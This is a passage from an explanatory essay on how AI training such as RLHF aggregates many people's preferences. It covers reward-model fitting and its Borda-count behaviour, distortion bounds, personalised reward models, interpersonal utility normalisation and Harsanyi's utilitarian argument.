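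A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard suggests that no rule will remove the problem entirely. A procedure is *straightforward* if each person has a best way to act regardless of what the others do. For these games, the theorem implies that if demonstrations matter little to people compared with what the machine does afterwards, a deterministic procedure can be straightforward only if it allows just two possible outcomes or lets one person choose the outcome. Allowing the machine to randomise widens the options only a little.

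The condition about how much demonstrations matter leaves a way to encourage honesty. In a follow-up, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), the machine learns from people doing work whose results they have to live with. If Ben has to spend an hour at whatever volume he sets, pretending to want 0 makes that hour worse for him. The paper proves that when people's own work matters enough to them, honesty is best under every procedure. With rewards in whole numbers up to 10, they would have to give that work more than ten times the weight of what the machine does later. Smaller weights also reduce the incentive to misreport. In a three-way plurality vote with three voters, the share of possible preferences that give a voter a reason to misreport falls from a third to a ninth when the act of voting carries the same weight as the outcome.

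This might work for a household robot that learns by watching people cook. It works less well for more powerful machines, because their later decisions matter far more than any demonstration. It doesn't work at all for someone who clicks on the better of two chatbot answers, since the click usually has no other consequence for them.

### From comparisons to one score

Clicks of this kind from human annotators are the main raw material of RLHF. Developers use them to fit a *reward model*, which gives every answer $y$ a score $r(y)$. The usual formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, assumes that an annotator prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability

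$$\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(z))}}.$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. If one scores 1 point higher, its predicted chance is 73%. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

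The record of each choice contains the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, but usually not who made the choice. If Ana always prefers one answer and Ben always prefers the other, the reward model treats their choices as one person's inconsistent choices. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as an annotator's identity or the instructions they were following.

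The record also leaves out how much the choice mattered to each person. Suppose 80 people prefer answer X to answer Y by 1 unit, 20 people prefer Y to X by 10 units, and the units are comparable between people. Giving everyone X rather than Y adds 80 units for the majority and takes 200 from the minority, so Y has the larger total. But if people always pick the answer they prefer, X wins 80% of the comparisons and the reward model scores it 1.39 higher than Y, whether the minority prefers Y by 10 units or 1,000.

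People's choices reveal more about how strong their preferences are when they choose less reliably, because weak preferences then produce nearly random choices that mostly cancel out, while strong ones still show. Suppose each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with their own utilities in place of $r$. The 80 pick X only 73% of the time, since they care so little, while the 20 pick Y almost always. X's win rate falls to 58%, which is still enough to win. If everyone's choices were much noisier, so that a gap of 10 units had the effect that 1 unit has here, X's win rate would fall to 47% and Y would win.

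Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more realistic example. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, but students who need the grant to afford college may never hear of it. The example is hypothetical, but it requires nothing unusual. The customers report their preferences accurately, and the developers follow the standard method.

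### Which answer wins

With only two answers, the reward model gives the higher score to the one most people prefer, but with three or more it may score another answer above the majority's favourite. Suppose 51% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 49% rank them B, C, A. Assume also that people choose without error and that developers collect the same number of comparisons for each pair.

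| Answer | Win rate against the others | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51% against B, 51% against C | 51% | 0 |
| B | 49% against A, 100% against C | 74.5% | 0.71 |
| C | 49% against A, 0% against B | 24.5% | −0.80 |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B gets the highest score. Ranking options by their average win rate is a voting rule called the *Borda count*. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when hidden context affects people's choices, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, if there is enough data and each answer can have any score.

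Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. The fit is best when no small change to any score would improve it, and the average win rate that the scores predict for each answer then equals its average win rate in the data. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted average, ranking the answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by their average win rate in the data. Predictions for individual pairs can still be badly wrong. The scores in the table imply that B beats A 67% of the time, but B narrowly loses to A in the data.

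Is B the better answer? The rankings can't settle it. Here are two sets of utilities that would produce exactly the same comparisons.

| | Utilities of the 51% | Utilities of the 49% | Average utility of A | Average utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild majority | A 10, B 9, C 0 | A 0, B 10, C 1 | 5.10 | 9.49 |
| Mild minority | A 10, B 1, C 0 | A 8, B 10, C 9 | 9.02 | 5.41 |

B has a much larger total if the majority barely minds getting B, while A has a much larger total if the minority barely minds getting A. Any method that uses only the comparisons must give the same answer in both cases, so it must get one of them wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which holds even with unlimited comparisons. The reward model does rank answers by average utility if people's utilities vary randomly around each answer's average, in the same way for every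 answer. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition, because one answer matters enormously to a few people and the other answers don't.

The winner also depends on factors unrelated to anyone's utilities, such as which answers are compared. Without C, A beats B by 51 to 49, so B wins only because the comparison includes C, which everyone ranks below B. In chatbot training, the model generates the candidate answers, often with many wordings of the same one, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that adding near-copies can change the scores of other answers. They also note that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting. This looks like data cleaning, but in this example it would make A the winner.

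In practice, one neural network scores every answer, so changing one score shifts others. Halpern and colleagues report that the fitted scores can then rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the lower-ranked one. Their result is for a simplified model in which scores depend on fixed features of the answers.

People can also manipulate the Borda count. The 51% could claim to rank the answers A, C, B, putting A's main rival below an answer they like even less. The average win rates would become 51% for A, 50% for C and 49% for B, so A would win. Unlike Ben with his volume dial, they wouldn't gain by exaggerating how strongly they felt, because comparisons don't record that.

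### How much of the total can be lost

Getting the order wrong matters little if the two answers are almost equally good. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the damage using *distortion*, a concept from voting theory. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any system could achieve to the average utility the trained system achieves. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, while 2 means people may be getting only half of what was possible.

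Their utilities run from 0 to 1, and each person prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x) - u(y)))$. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably people's choices follow their preferences. At $\beta = 0$ everyone picks at random, and as it grows, choices become free of error. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}.$$

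The proof uses a population much like the 80 and the 20. A small minority loves one answer and gets nothing from the rest, while everyone else slightly prefers any of the other answers. Gölz and colleagues choose the size of the minority so that every comparison between two answers splits exactly 50–50. The minority's favourite has the highest average utility, but no amount of comparison data can distinguish it from the others.

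RLHF has higher distortion than this minimum. Gölz and colleagues first analyse RLHF without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, in which case it amounts to choosing the Borda winner. Its distortion is then at most the square of the expression above, and for large $\beta$ it is at least about $\beta$, which is twice the minimum.

| $\beta$ | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF without the penalty |
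|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.00 |

RLHF's distortion gets worse when there is a limit on how far the chatbot may move from its original behaviour. The distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$, and it can be unbounded if developers choose which answers to compare in certain uneven ways. This is because one set of scores can't match all the win rates when people disagree, so fitting favours the pairs that are compared most often. Suppose most comparisons involve an answer that the chatbot was originally very unlikely to give. The limit keeps the chatbot from moving to that answer, so it has to choose among the others using scores that fit them poorly.

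An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the minimum in every setting that Gölz and colleagues study. It looks for a mix of answers that no other allowed mix would beat on average in direct comparisons, without giving each answer a single score. In the example with three answers, it would always give A, because A beats both of the others. But A does not maximise total satisfaction if the majority prefers it only mildly, so the method is optimal only in the sense that its worst case is as good as possible.

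All these figures are worst cases. Gölz and colleagues did not measure how much utility any deployed chatbot loses, and the loss may be small where people mostly agree. But the results show that training on pooled comparisons, even with more data, need not produce the simple utilitarian AI that Russell described to Gardels, which would maximise total satisfaction.

Objections to adding up utilities therefore don't automatically apply to today's chatbots, and neither does Russell's defence. The students who need the Pell Grant lose out here because the system fails to add up what people have at stake. They are included in the sense that each of their choices counts as one vote, but not in the sense of an equally weighted sum of utilities. Some people may prefer this. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count tends to give extreme preferences less weight than a sum would,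 and that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### What 1,500 people asked for

A person's choice between two answers also doesn't show why they made it. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) looked for the reasons in PRISM, a survey of 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries, including samples that match the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants were asked to write two to five sentences telling an AI model how to behave, and their answers averaged 40 words. One researcher labelled all the answers using a list of values adapted from cross-cultural psychology, noting whether each person wanted a value, rejected it or had mixed feelings about it.

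Truthfulness was by far the most common request, made by 49% of people. Every other value came in below a quarter.

| Value | Wanted it | Mixed | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Helpfulness and friendliness | 348 | 8 | 6 |
| Usefulness | 334 | 0 | 0 |
| Politeness | 331 | 4 | 4 |
| Human-like behaviour | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Guardrails on content | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Influencing users or being biased | 12 | 5 | 265 |

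People meant different things even by truthfulness. Most just asked for facts or accuracy. Among those who said more, some wanted claims backed by experts or reliable sources, some wanted every side of a question so they could decide for themselves, and some wanted unpopular claims that they thought political correctness was suppressing. A chatbot that always deferred to experts would please those who wanted expert backing and annoy those who wanted the unpopular claims. Many requests also had conditions, such as not sounding human unless the user asks for it, and people can't express a condition by choosing once between two answers.

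The low percentages are weaker evidence of disagreement than they seem, because someone who didn't mention politeness may still want it, and people tend not to ask for what they already get. Nobody rejected truthfulness or usefulness. The clearest conflicts are over human-like behaviour and guardrails, and they involve fairly few people. About 9% of the whole sample wanted an AI to seem human, and 5% objected to it. The labels are also somewhat subjective. A second researcher independently labelled a tenth of the answers, and the two researchers' agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

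Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that RLHF flattens such differences into one model. Their survey doesn't test this directly, because they didn't train a model on the answers, but it does show that people express distinctions that comparisons alone wouldn't record. In a sample of 50 PRISM conversations, they also found two cases in which a user chose the answer with the most factual errors, presumably without noticing. So even if people want truthful answers, their choices sometimes suggest that they don't.

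Of the two contested values, whether an AI sounds human can be a separate setting for each user, like the separate rooms for Ana, Ben and Chloe, but guardrails often can't be, because what an AI tells one person may help that person harm another.

### A model for each person or group

Where people can have different settings, developers can keep track of who made each choice. The most direct approach would be to fit a separate reward model for each user, but nobody makes enough comparisons for that. Personalised methods therefore share most of the work. In one common design, person $i$'s score for an answer is

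$$r_i(y) = w_{i1}\,r_1(y) + w_{i2}\,r_2(y) + \dots + w_{iK}\,r_K(y).$$

The components $r_1$ to $r_K$ might capture things like warmth, brevity or caution, though the fitting doesn't label them. Everyone's comparisons help to fit the components, so each person's own comparisons only have to determine $K$ weights. According to Halpern and colleagues, a handful of comparisons per person can be enough. This approach preserves the pattern in each person's choices, which pooled training discards. But if someone's tastes don't resemble any mix of the shared components, their model will be inaccurate.

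With only one comparison from each person, developers can't tell a population that is indifferent between two answers from one split between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what types of people there are and how common each type is. Developers could then choose which quantity to maximise, but they wouldn't know which type a particular user belongs to.

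Another approach is to group people by what is already known about them. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that cluster annotators by demographics or by their choices and fit one reward model to each cluster. But people belong to many groups at once. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, address this by learning a mix of answers for each group and giving each user a blend of the mixes for all their groups. The method needs one comparison from each person, plus their group memberships. They prove that it achieves the best possible distortion bound for every group at once, compared with the best single mix for that group. Adding groups requires little extra data, but to get the same accuracy for a group that makes up 1% of users, developers need roughly a hundred times as many people as they would for the whole population.

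Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The ratings served as utilities, and the system received only one simulated comparison per person. One of the six overlapping groups included everyone, and the others were based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. For each method, they measured the distortion for whichever group fared worst.

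| Method | Average distortion for the worst-off group |
|---|---|
| Group-based learning | 1.08 |
| Serving the four coffees at random | 1.12 |
| The same learning method without group information | 1.25 |
| Nash learning for the whole population | 1.28 |

The two methods that learned one mix for everybody (third and fourth rows) raised average welfare compared with serving coffee at random, but they made several groups worse off, including the group that ended up worst off. Wojtowicz and colleagues found something similar for individuals when a shared chatbot maximised total welfare.

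The group-based method clearly helped, but the test was an easy one. Brodkey and colleagues picked the coffee groups by judgement after looking at some of the data, partly because those groups had unusual preferences. They didn't compare their method with RLHF, and choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing answers to any question. In a second test, a language model playing 16 characters, rather than people, rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. The worst-group figures were 1.07 for the group-based method and 1.36 for Nash learning.

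How well a group model preserves individual preferences depends on how alike the group's members are. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the system is free to give it, almost nothing is lost. If group membership doesn't predict preferences, the worst case is no better than with one model for everybody. A coffee expert who dislikes what other experts like is outvoted by those experts instead of by the whole population. Personal models avoid this, but Halpern and colleagues warn that such models may narrow what people see and reinforce their existing views. What a system shows people can also change what they want later.

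None of these models determines what an AI should do when several people have to share one outcome. Even with perfectly accurate models of Ana, Ben and Chloe, an AI with only one room still needs an aggregation rule. It also needs guardrails to protect people other than the user.

An AI that learns a separate model of each person's preferences cannot simply add their scores together. If the models learn from comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, people who choose more consistently get larger gaps between the scores of their options. Suppose Ana picks music over silence 95% of the time and Ben picks silence over music 73% of the time. Her fitted gap would be about 2.9 and his about 1, so a sum would favour music. Ana may care three times as much, or they may care equally and Ben may have chosen less consistently because he was tired.

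## Putting different people's preferences on one scale

*Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* points out that people's choices alone can't show whose preference is stronger. Knowing each person's preferences perfectly wouldn't help either, because a utility function has no fixed unit.

To see why, multiply all of Ana's utilities by a positive number $a$ and add any number $b$. For a gamble that gives outcome $x_k$ with probability $p_k$, the new average utility is

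$$\sum_k p_k\big(a\,u(x_k) + b\big) = a\sum_k p_k\,u(x_k) + b,$$

because the probabilities add up to 1. Every gamble's average changes in the same way, so their order stays the same. An AI could double all of Ana's scores, and nothing she ever chose would favour one set of numbers over the other.

The sum depends on which set the AI uses. Here are the three shared evenings from the one-room example, where each person scores their own choice 10 and the other two 2.

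| Shared evening | Original total | Total with Ana's scores doubled | Total with 100 added to Ana's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 14 | 24 | 114 |
| Silence | 14 | 16 | 114 |
| Talk | 14 | 16 | 114 |

Doubling Ana's numbers gives her the room, although her preferences have not changed. The same goes for the earlier version in which she "cared a little more" and scored music at 13. Multiplying 10, 2 and 2 by 1.375 and subtracting 0.75 gives 13, 2 and 2, so both sets of scores represent the same preferences over these evenings. We could say that she cared more only because the example assumed that everyone's numbers were already on one scale.

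Adding 100 to all of Ana's scores doesn't change which option has the highest total, because it raises every total equally. It would matter to an AI that guaranteed everyone a score of at least 4, because Ana would be above the minimum whatever the AI chose. *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002) distinguishes the two kinds of comparison involved. Adding up scores requires comparing *units*, such as whether Ana gains more from music than Ben loses. Guaranteeing a minimum or favouring the worst-off requires comparing *levels*, such as whether Ana is better off than Ben.

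Anyone who adds people's utilities has to choose a multiplier for each person, and Harsanyi's argument for adding doesn't determine them. (Multiplying people's gains instead of adding them would make the choice of unit irrelevant.) Choosing the multipliers by a general procedure is called *normalisation*.

### From worst to best

The simplest procedure gives everyone's worst option a 0 and their best option a 1:

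$$v(x) = \frac{u(x) - u_{\min}}{u_{\max} - u_{\min}}$$

Doubling Ana's scores doubles the top and bottom of this fraction, so the fraction stays the same. Ana, Ben and Chloe each score 1 for their own choice and 0 for the other two, so the three evenings tie again.

If the scale covers only tonight's options, they would also tie when Ben had a migraine that made music agonising and Ana only slightly preferred music to silence. If the scale covers whole lives, from the worst to the best that each person can conceive of, the severity of Ben's migraine affects the comparison. Suppose Ana finds a life with silence tonight as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of her best life and a 30% chance of her worst. If music tonight would raise the equivalent chance of her best life to 70.01%, she gains 0.0001. If music would lower Ben's equivalent chance from 70% to 69.9%, he loses 0.001, ten times as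 much.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, call these the narrow and broad versions of a method, and prefer the broad one. Narrow scaling ignores how much is at stake, and it can also lead to circular choices. Suppose ten people rank the evenings from best to worst. Four choose talk, silence, music; three choose music, talk, silence; and three choose silence, music, talk. When only two evenings are on offer, each person's preferred evening scores 1 and the other scores 0, so adding the scores is the same as taking a majority vote. Silence beats music by 7 to 3, talk beats silence by 7 to 3, and music beats talk by 6 to 4. The broad version avoids this but needs far more information, because the AI has to place an ordinary evening on a scale that covers all possible lives.

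### Hausman's argument against preference theories

In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that anyone who equates well-being with preference satisfaction must use the broad zero-to-one scale. Earlier writers had defended this scale as a fair way to treat people, but Hausman derived it from what preference satisfaction means.

*Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence* (Sevilla, 2009) lays out an argument that, if Ana and Ben each have the life they rank highest, they must be equally well off. To call one of them better off, we would need further information, such as which of them feels happier, and a theory based only on preferences treats such information as irrelevant. The same holds if each has the life they rank lowest. These two points are the ends of a shared scale, and each person's choices between gambles place every other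 life in between. If someone's utilities have no upper or lower limit, the scale has no ends and this comparison can't be made.

Hausman thought the resulting comparisons were plainly wrong. Suppose Chloe's life stands at 0.8, and she then conceives of a life so wonderful that her scale becomes twice as long. Her life now stands at 0.4, and the gaps between the lives she had already considered are half as large. She therefore counts as worse off and has half her previous influence on the total, although only her imagination has changed. Hausman took this as an objection to preference theories, not to his reading of them. His argument has three premises: preference theories permit only zero-to-one comparisons, these comparisons are unfair, and a theory of well-being is untenable if it doesn't permit ethically acceptable comparisons. If all three are true, well-being is not preference satisfaction.

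In *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, a reply to Hausman, Weintraub (1996) rejects his arguments for the first premise. She also argues that the third premise, if correct, would undermine other plausible accounts of what is good for people. Anyone who hopes to escape the problem by switching to another theory would therefore have to find one that passes the same test.

MacAskill and colleagues also reject the first premise, arguing that there are other ways of scaling preferences. This isn't quite enough to refute Hausman, who could accept that other formulas exist and ask what they measure. If Ana and Ben both have everything as they want it, it is hard to see what could make her preferences *more satisfied* than his. Rossi (2011), in *Degrees of Preference and Degrees of Preference Satisfaction*, rejects an assumption behind that question, namely that how satisfied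 someone's preferences are is simply a matter of how much they prefer what they got to the alternatives.

Sevilla objects to the rule itself. Suppose John has his top choice but is depressed, while someone else has theirs and is happy. Under the rule, they are equally well off. The objection works against economists who define preferences purely by observable choices. It works less well if preferences can be about anything, including moods, since John would presumably rank the same life without depression higher and so wouldn't be at the top of his scale.

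An AI designer might not need to settle any of this. MacAskill and colleagues point out that a scale can be a fair procedure even if there is no fact about whose preferences are stronger. A designer could give everyone the same range for the same reason that each voter gets one vote, without claiming that people are equally well off at the top of their ranges. The imagination problem would then be an objection to how much influence Chloe has, and designers could weigh it against the faults of other procedures.

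### Giving everyone an equal say

MacAskill and colleagues think zero-to-one scaling gives too much influence to anyone who rates almost everything at one of two levels. They write mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, with theories taking the place of people. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1% confidence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. If the family has four members, saving them is worth roughly 4 parts in 20 billion on the utilitarian scale, while the lie costs the full 1 on the absolutist scale. Zero-to-one scaling therefore favours not lying, and would still do so if she gave the absolutist theory a probability of 0.000001%.

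Their alternative is to give everyone's utilities the same *variance*, which is the average squared distance from the mean. To do this, the AI divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Suppose Ana still scores music at 10 and everything else at 2, while Ben scores silence at 10, talk at 6 and music at 2. The table shifts each person's scores so that their worst option is 0, which doesn't change how the options rank by total.

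| | Music | Silence | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, zero to one | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, zero to one | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Total, zero to one** | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ana, equal variance | 2.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, equal variance | 0 | 2.45 | 1.22 |
| **Total, equal variance** | 2.12 | 2.45 | 1.22 |

Ana's and Ben's original scores both have a range of 8. Ben's score for talk equals his average, so his scores have a smaller standard deviation than Ana's. Dividing each person's scores by their own standard deviation therefore gives Ben the larger range. As a result, silence wins under equal variance but ties with music on the zero-to-one scale.

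The case for equal variance starts from the idea that everyone should have an *equal say*. Someone who is indifferent between all options has no say, so one way to measure a person's say is by how far their utilities are from complete indifference. Another way is by how much a little extra weight on their preferences would achieve if nobody knew what everyone else wanted. Both measures can be made precise in more than one way.

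| How to measure a person's say | What has to be equal |
|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from indifference | Variance |
| Total of the absolute distances from indifference | Average distance from the median option |
| Largest single distance from indifference | Range, as in zero-to-one scaling |
| Chance of changing the choice | Average gap between two options |
| Expected benefit, to that person, of changing the choice | Variance |

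MacAskill and colleagues tentatively favour variance because it is the only method that both approaches support, and because the versions of those approaches that lead to it seem most natural to them. They admit that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right measure. If the aim is to limit how much anyone can dominate a single choice, the largest distance seems at least as natural, which leads back to zero-to-one scaling.

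The last row of the table also shows why equal variance gives people a reason to be honest, but only while they don't know which options are in contention. Suppose Ben has no idea which two options will be close. His chance of tipping the choice between them is proportional to the gap he *reports*, and the benefit to him is the gap he *really* has. The product of the two gaps, summed over all pairs, is a multiple of the covariance between his reported and real utilities. Among reports with the same variance, this covariance is highest when the report matches his real preferences.

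### One person against five billion

Thomas Cederborg, in a 2025 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, objected that equal variance can let one person outvote billions. Suppose there are $N$ options with equal weight, and someone wants exactly one of them. Score that option at 1 and the rest at 0. The variance is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right) \approx \frac{1}{N},$$

so the standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt{N}$. After division by it, this person's gain from getting the option is about $\sqrt{N}$. Now take someone who finds half the options good and half bad, scored at 1 and 0. The standard deviation is $\tfrac{1}{2}$, so the range after rescaling is 2. If $N$ is $10^{20}$, the first person gains ten billion from the chosen option, which balances the losses of five billion people of the second kind.

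There could plausibly be $10^{20}$ options if each is a detailed description of the future, since 67 yes-or-no details already give more than that many combinations. Someone who cares about just one of the 67 details finds half the combinations good, and so has a range of 2. Someone who cares equally about all 67, and gets partial credit for each, has a range of about 16. To have a range of ten billion, a person must want exactly one combination and regard a future with 66 details right as no better than one with none. Few people are like that, but even one would be a problem for an AI that serves everyone on Earth.

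The result also depends on how the AI counts options. In general, if a share $p$ of the total weight is on options that a person finds good, and the rest are equally bad, the gap after rescaling is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

Suppose the options are music, silence and talk, and each of the three people wants only their own. Each has a $p$ of one third and a gap of 2.12, so the options tie. If the AI then lists talk under 998 separate topics, all equally good to Chloe, there are 1,000 options. Ana's and Ben's gaps rise to 31.6 but Chloe's rises only to 22.4, so talk now loses to both music and silence, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Stuart Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* includes "cloning indifference" among the properties to check in a scaling method. Scaling to equal variance, with every option weighted equally, is sensitive to this kind of duplication.

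MacAskill and colleagues would weight options by a fixed prior probability, one that doesn't change as the decision-maker learns more, rather than equally. Talk could then keep a third of the weight however many topics it covers. This solves the problem of duplicates but doesn't answer Cederborg's objection. However the weights are set, they add up to 1, so at least one of the $N$ options has a weight of $1/N$ or less. Anyone who wants only that option gets a gap of at least about $\sqrt{N}$. Somebody also has to choose the prior, and people gain influence because their wishes are unlikely. Using only the available options would cap the gap at 2 when there are just two, but that is narrow scaling, which has the problem of circular choices.

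People can gain influence by reporting false preferences. If they know the choice is down to two options, they can put one at the top, the other at the bottom and everything else exactly in the middle. With $10^{20}$ options, this gives anyone a gap of about 14 billion between the two. If all five billion people did this, they would easily defeat the one person with an unusual wish. So Cederborg's example works best when people are honest, or when the AI learns their preferences so well that lying is pointless, which is what value learning aims for. If only some people lie, the honest ones lose almost all their influence.

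Zero-to-one scaling avoids this problem. The person who wants one option gains 1 from it, and each person in the other group loses at most 1, so two of them are enough to win. The number of options doesn't matter, so listing talk by topic makes no difference. People can still gain by exaggerating, for instance by reporting 1 for everything they find acceptable and 0 for everything else, but nobody can report a gap larger than 1. Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that no normalisation is completely immune to lying if it respects Pareto improvements and doesn't make one person a dictator. But a lie can achieve far less under zero-to-one scaling than under the other method.

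For an AI that serves billions of people, the hard limit seems more important than the finer balance that equal variance offers. But it gives a lot of weight to someone like Sophie's absolutist, who finds half of all futures unacceptable and makes no further distinctions. That person has a full 1 at stake whenever a decision crosses the line between acceptable and unacceptable, while most people's everyday wishes count for a tiny fraction of that.

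### Preferences about being someone else

Both methods look at how each person's utilities are spread and ignore whether Ana's whole life matters more to her than Ben's does to him. A tradition that began with Harsanyi in 1953 tries to recover this information from a richer kind of preference, called an *extended preference*. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) gives an example in which Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Makena can also have a preference between eating meat as Makena, with Makena's tastes, and eating fish as Laurence, with Laurence's tastes. If one person's extended preferences also cover gambles over such alternatives, they put everybody's lives on a single scale.

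Everyone would share that scale if all rational, well-informed people had the same extended preferences. Harsanyi thought they would, because differences in preference have causes, and the description of each alternative can include those causes. Greaves and Lederman use an example from the philosopher John Broome to show why this argument fails. Olga values intellectual achievement and Neil values a high salary. Olga would rather be an academic who loves academic life than a banker who loves banking, even when the descriptions include everything that led to those tastes. Neil would rather be the banker. Including their upbringings in the descriptions doesn't stop those upbringings from affecting which life each of them prefers.

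Greaves and Lederman argue that having an AI combine people's extended preferences instead leads to a trilemma. Olga may think so little of bankers' values that she would prefer an academic life even if she had Neil's tastes. If her extended preferences help determine what is good for Neil, the theory can conclude that he is better off in a career he doesn't want. It is then no longer a theory on which people are better off when they get what they themselves prefer.

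To prevent this, the theory could require rational people's preferences to follow the facts about who is better off. Then if Olga and Neil can both be rational while disagreeing about academics and bankers, neither life is better than the other, and they aren't equally good either. In a large population, somebody will disagree about almost any pair of lives, so the theory would provide hardly any comparisons. For example, if even one rational person thought education was a curse, we could not say that an educated life is better than an otherwise identical uneducated one.

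The remaining option is to define rationality so that all rational people agree. But this is circular, because what is good for Neil then depends on what rational people prefer, and what counts as rational depends on what is good for Neil. Greaves and Lederman compare this to explaining why 1 + 1 = 2 by saying that rational people believe it, where being rational includes having true beliefs about arithmetic. The preferences that all rational people share might also be very different from anything Neil now values. Greaves and Lederman conclude that extended preferences are a real kind of preference but not a promising basis for comparing people's well-being.

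This verdict matters for AI systems that might try to simulate what it is like to be each person. Even if a perfect simulation showed Olga exactly what Neil's life is like, she could still rank it by her own values, and so could an AI built to imitate her.

Greaves and Lederman suggest two other ways to compare preferences between people. One is to derive the comparisons from the structure of each person's own preferences, as zero-to-one scaling and equal variance do. The other is to accept as a basic fact that some desires are stronger than others, both between people and within one person. We seem to assume such a fact when we say that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another child does.

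*Weighted utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the market* describes another possible unit, the smallest difference a person can notice. If Ana can tell apart 20 steps between silence and loud music and Ben only 8, the difference between silence and loud music counts as 20 units for her and 8 for him. The unit makes comparisons meaningful, but the paper does not claim that it is the right basis for them. Ana may just have better hearing, and Ben may care more about his 8 steps than Ana does about her 20.

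### Why pleasure raises a different problem

A hedonic total, the sum of pleasure minus pain, doesn't have this difficulty in the same form. If pleasure comes in amounts, Ana may feel more of it than Ben does, even if nobody can tell. The unit is arbitrary, as it is for length, but it applies to both of them. Greaves and Lederman note that hedonists could base comparisons on similar brain states. Two utility functions provide no such basis for comparison.

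Hedonists lack a way to measure amounts of pleasure. Narens and Luce (1983) trace many economists' doubts to William Stanley Jevons, who saw no way to compare the amount of feeling in one mind with that in another. The economist Lionel Robbins wrote in 1932 that "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people". If Ana rates an evening 8 out of 10 and Ben rates it 4, she may have enjoyed it twice as much, or she may just give higher ratings. According to Sevilla, this problem helped push economists to focus on choices instead of pleasure. He thinks the solution is to match kinds of feeling to kinds of brain state, which would let observers compare people without relying on their ratings.

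List accepts that the evidence alone can't settle how much people feel, but denies that this makes comparison impossible. He compares the problem to translation, where several ways of translating a language may fit everything its speakers do, yet people translate successfully because they share conventions. Similarly, people could agree to treat some observable sign as a fixed measure of feeling, or to give certain states a fixed moral significance. An AI could use such a convention, but the evidence wouldn't show that it was correct. The choice of convention could also decide who gets the room. One based on facial expressions would favour Ana if she smiles easily and Ben doesn't.

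If, as Greaves and Lederman suggest, some desires are simply stronger than others, then Ana's desire for music and Ben's desire for silence would have real strengths on a common scale, and adding them would make sense. But an AI couldn't learn those strengths from choices or utility functions, so it would have to measure them in some other way, just as it would have to measure pleasure.

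## Harsanyi's argument for adding

An AI that could measure Ana's and Ben's desires on a common scale would still need a reason to add the measurements rather than multiply them or consider only the smallest. Most earlier utilitarians assumed without argument that adding was right. In 1955 Harsanyi published an argument for it, the social-aggregation theorem. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, rank the theorem among the most important contributions to ethics of the last century.

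The theorem is about *prospects*, which assign probabilities to possible outcomes. For example, leaving your umbrella at home might give you an even chance of getting wet. Harsanyi assumed that expected utility theory holds both for each person's ranking of prospects and for the overall moral ranking, which is the one an AI acts on. He linked the two with a principle called *ex ante Pareto*. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better overall. "Ex ante" means that people judge the prospects before they know the outcome.

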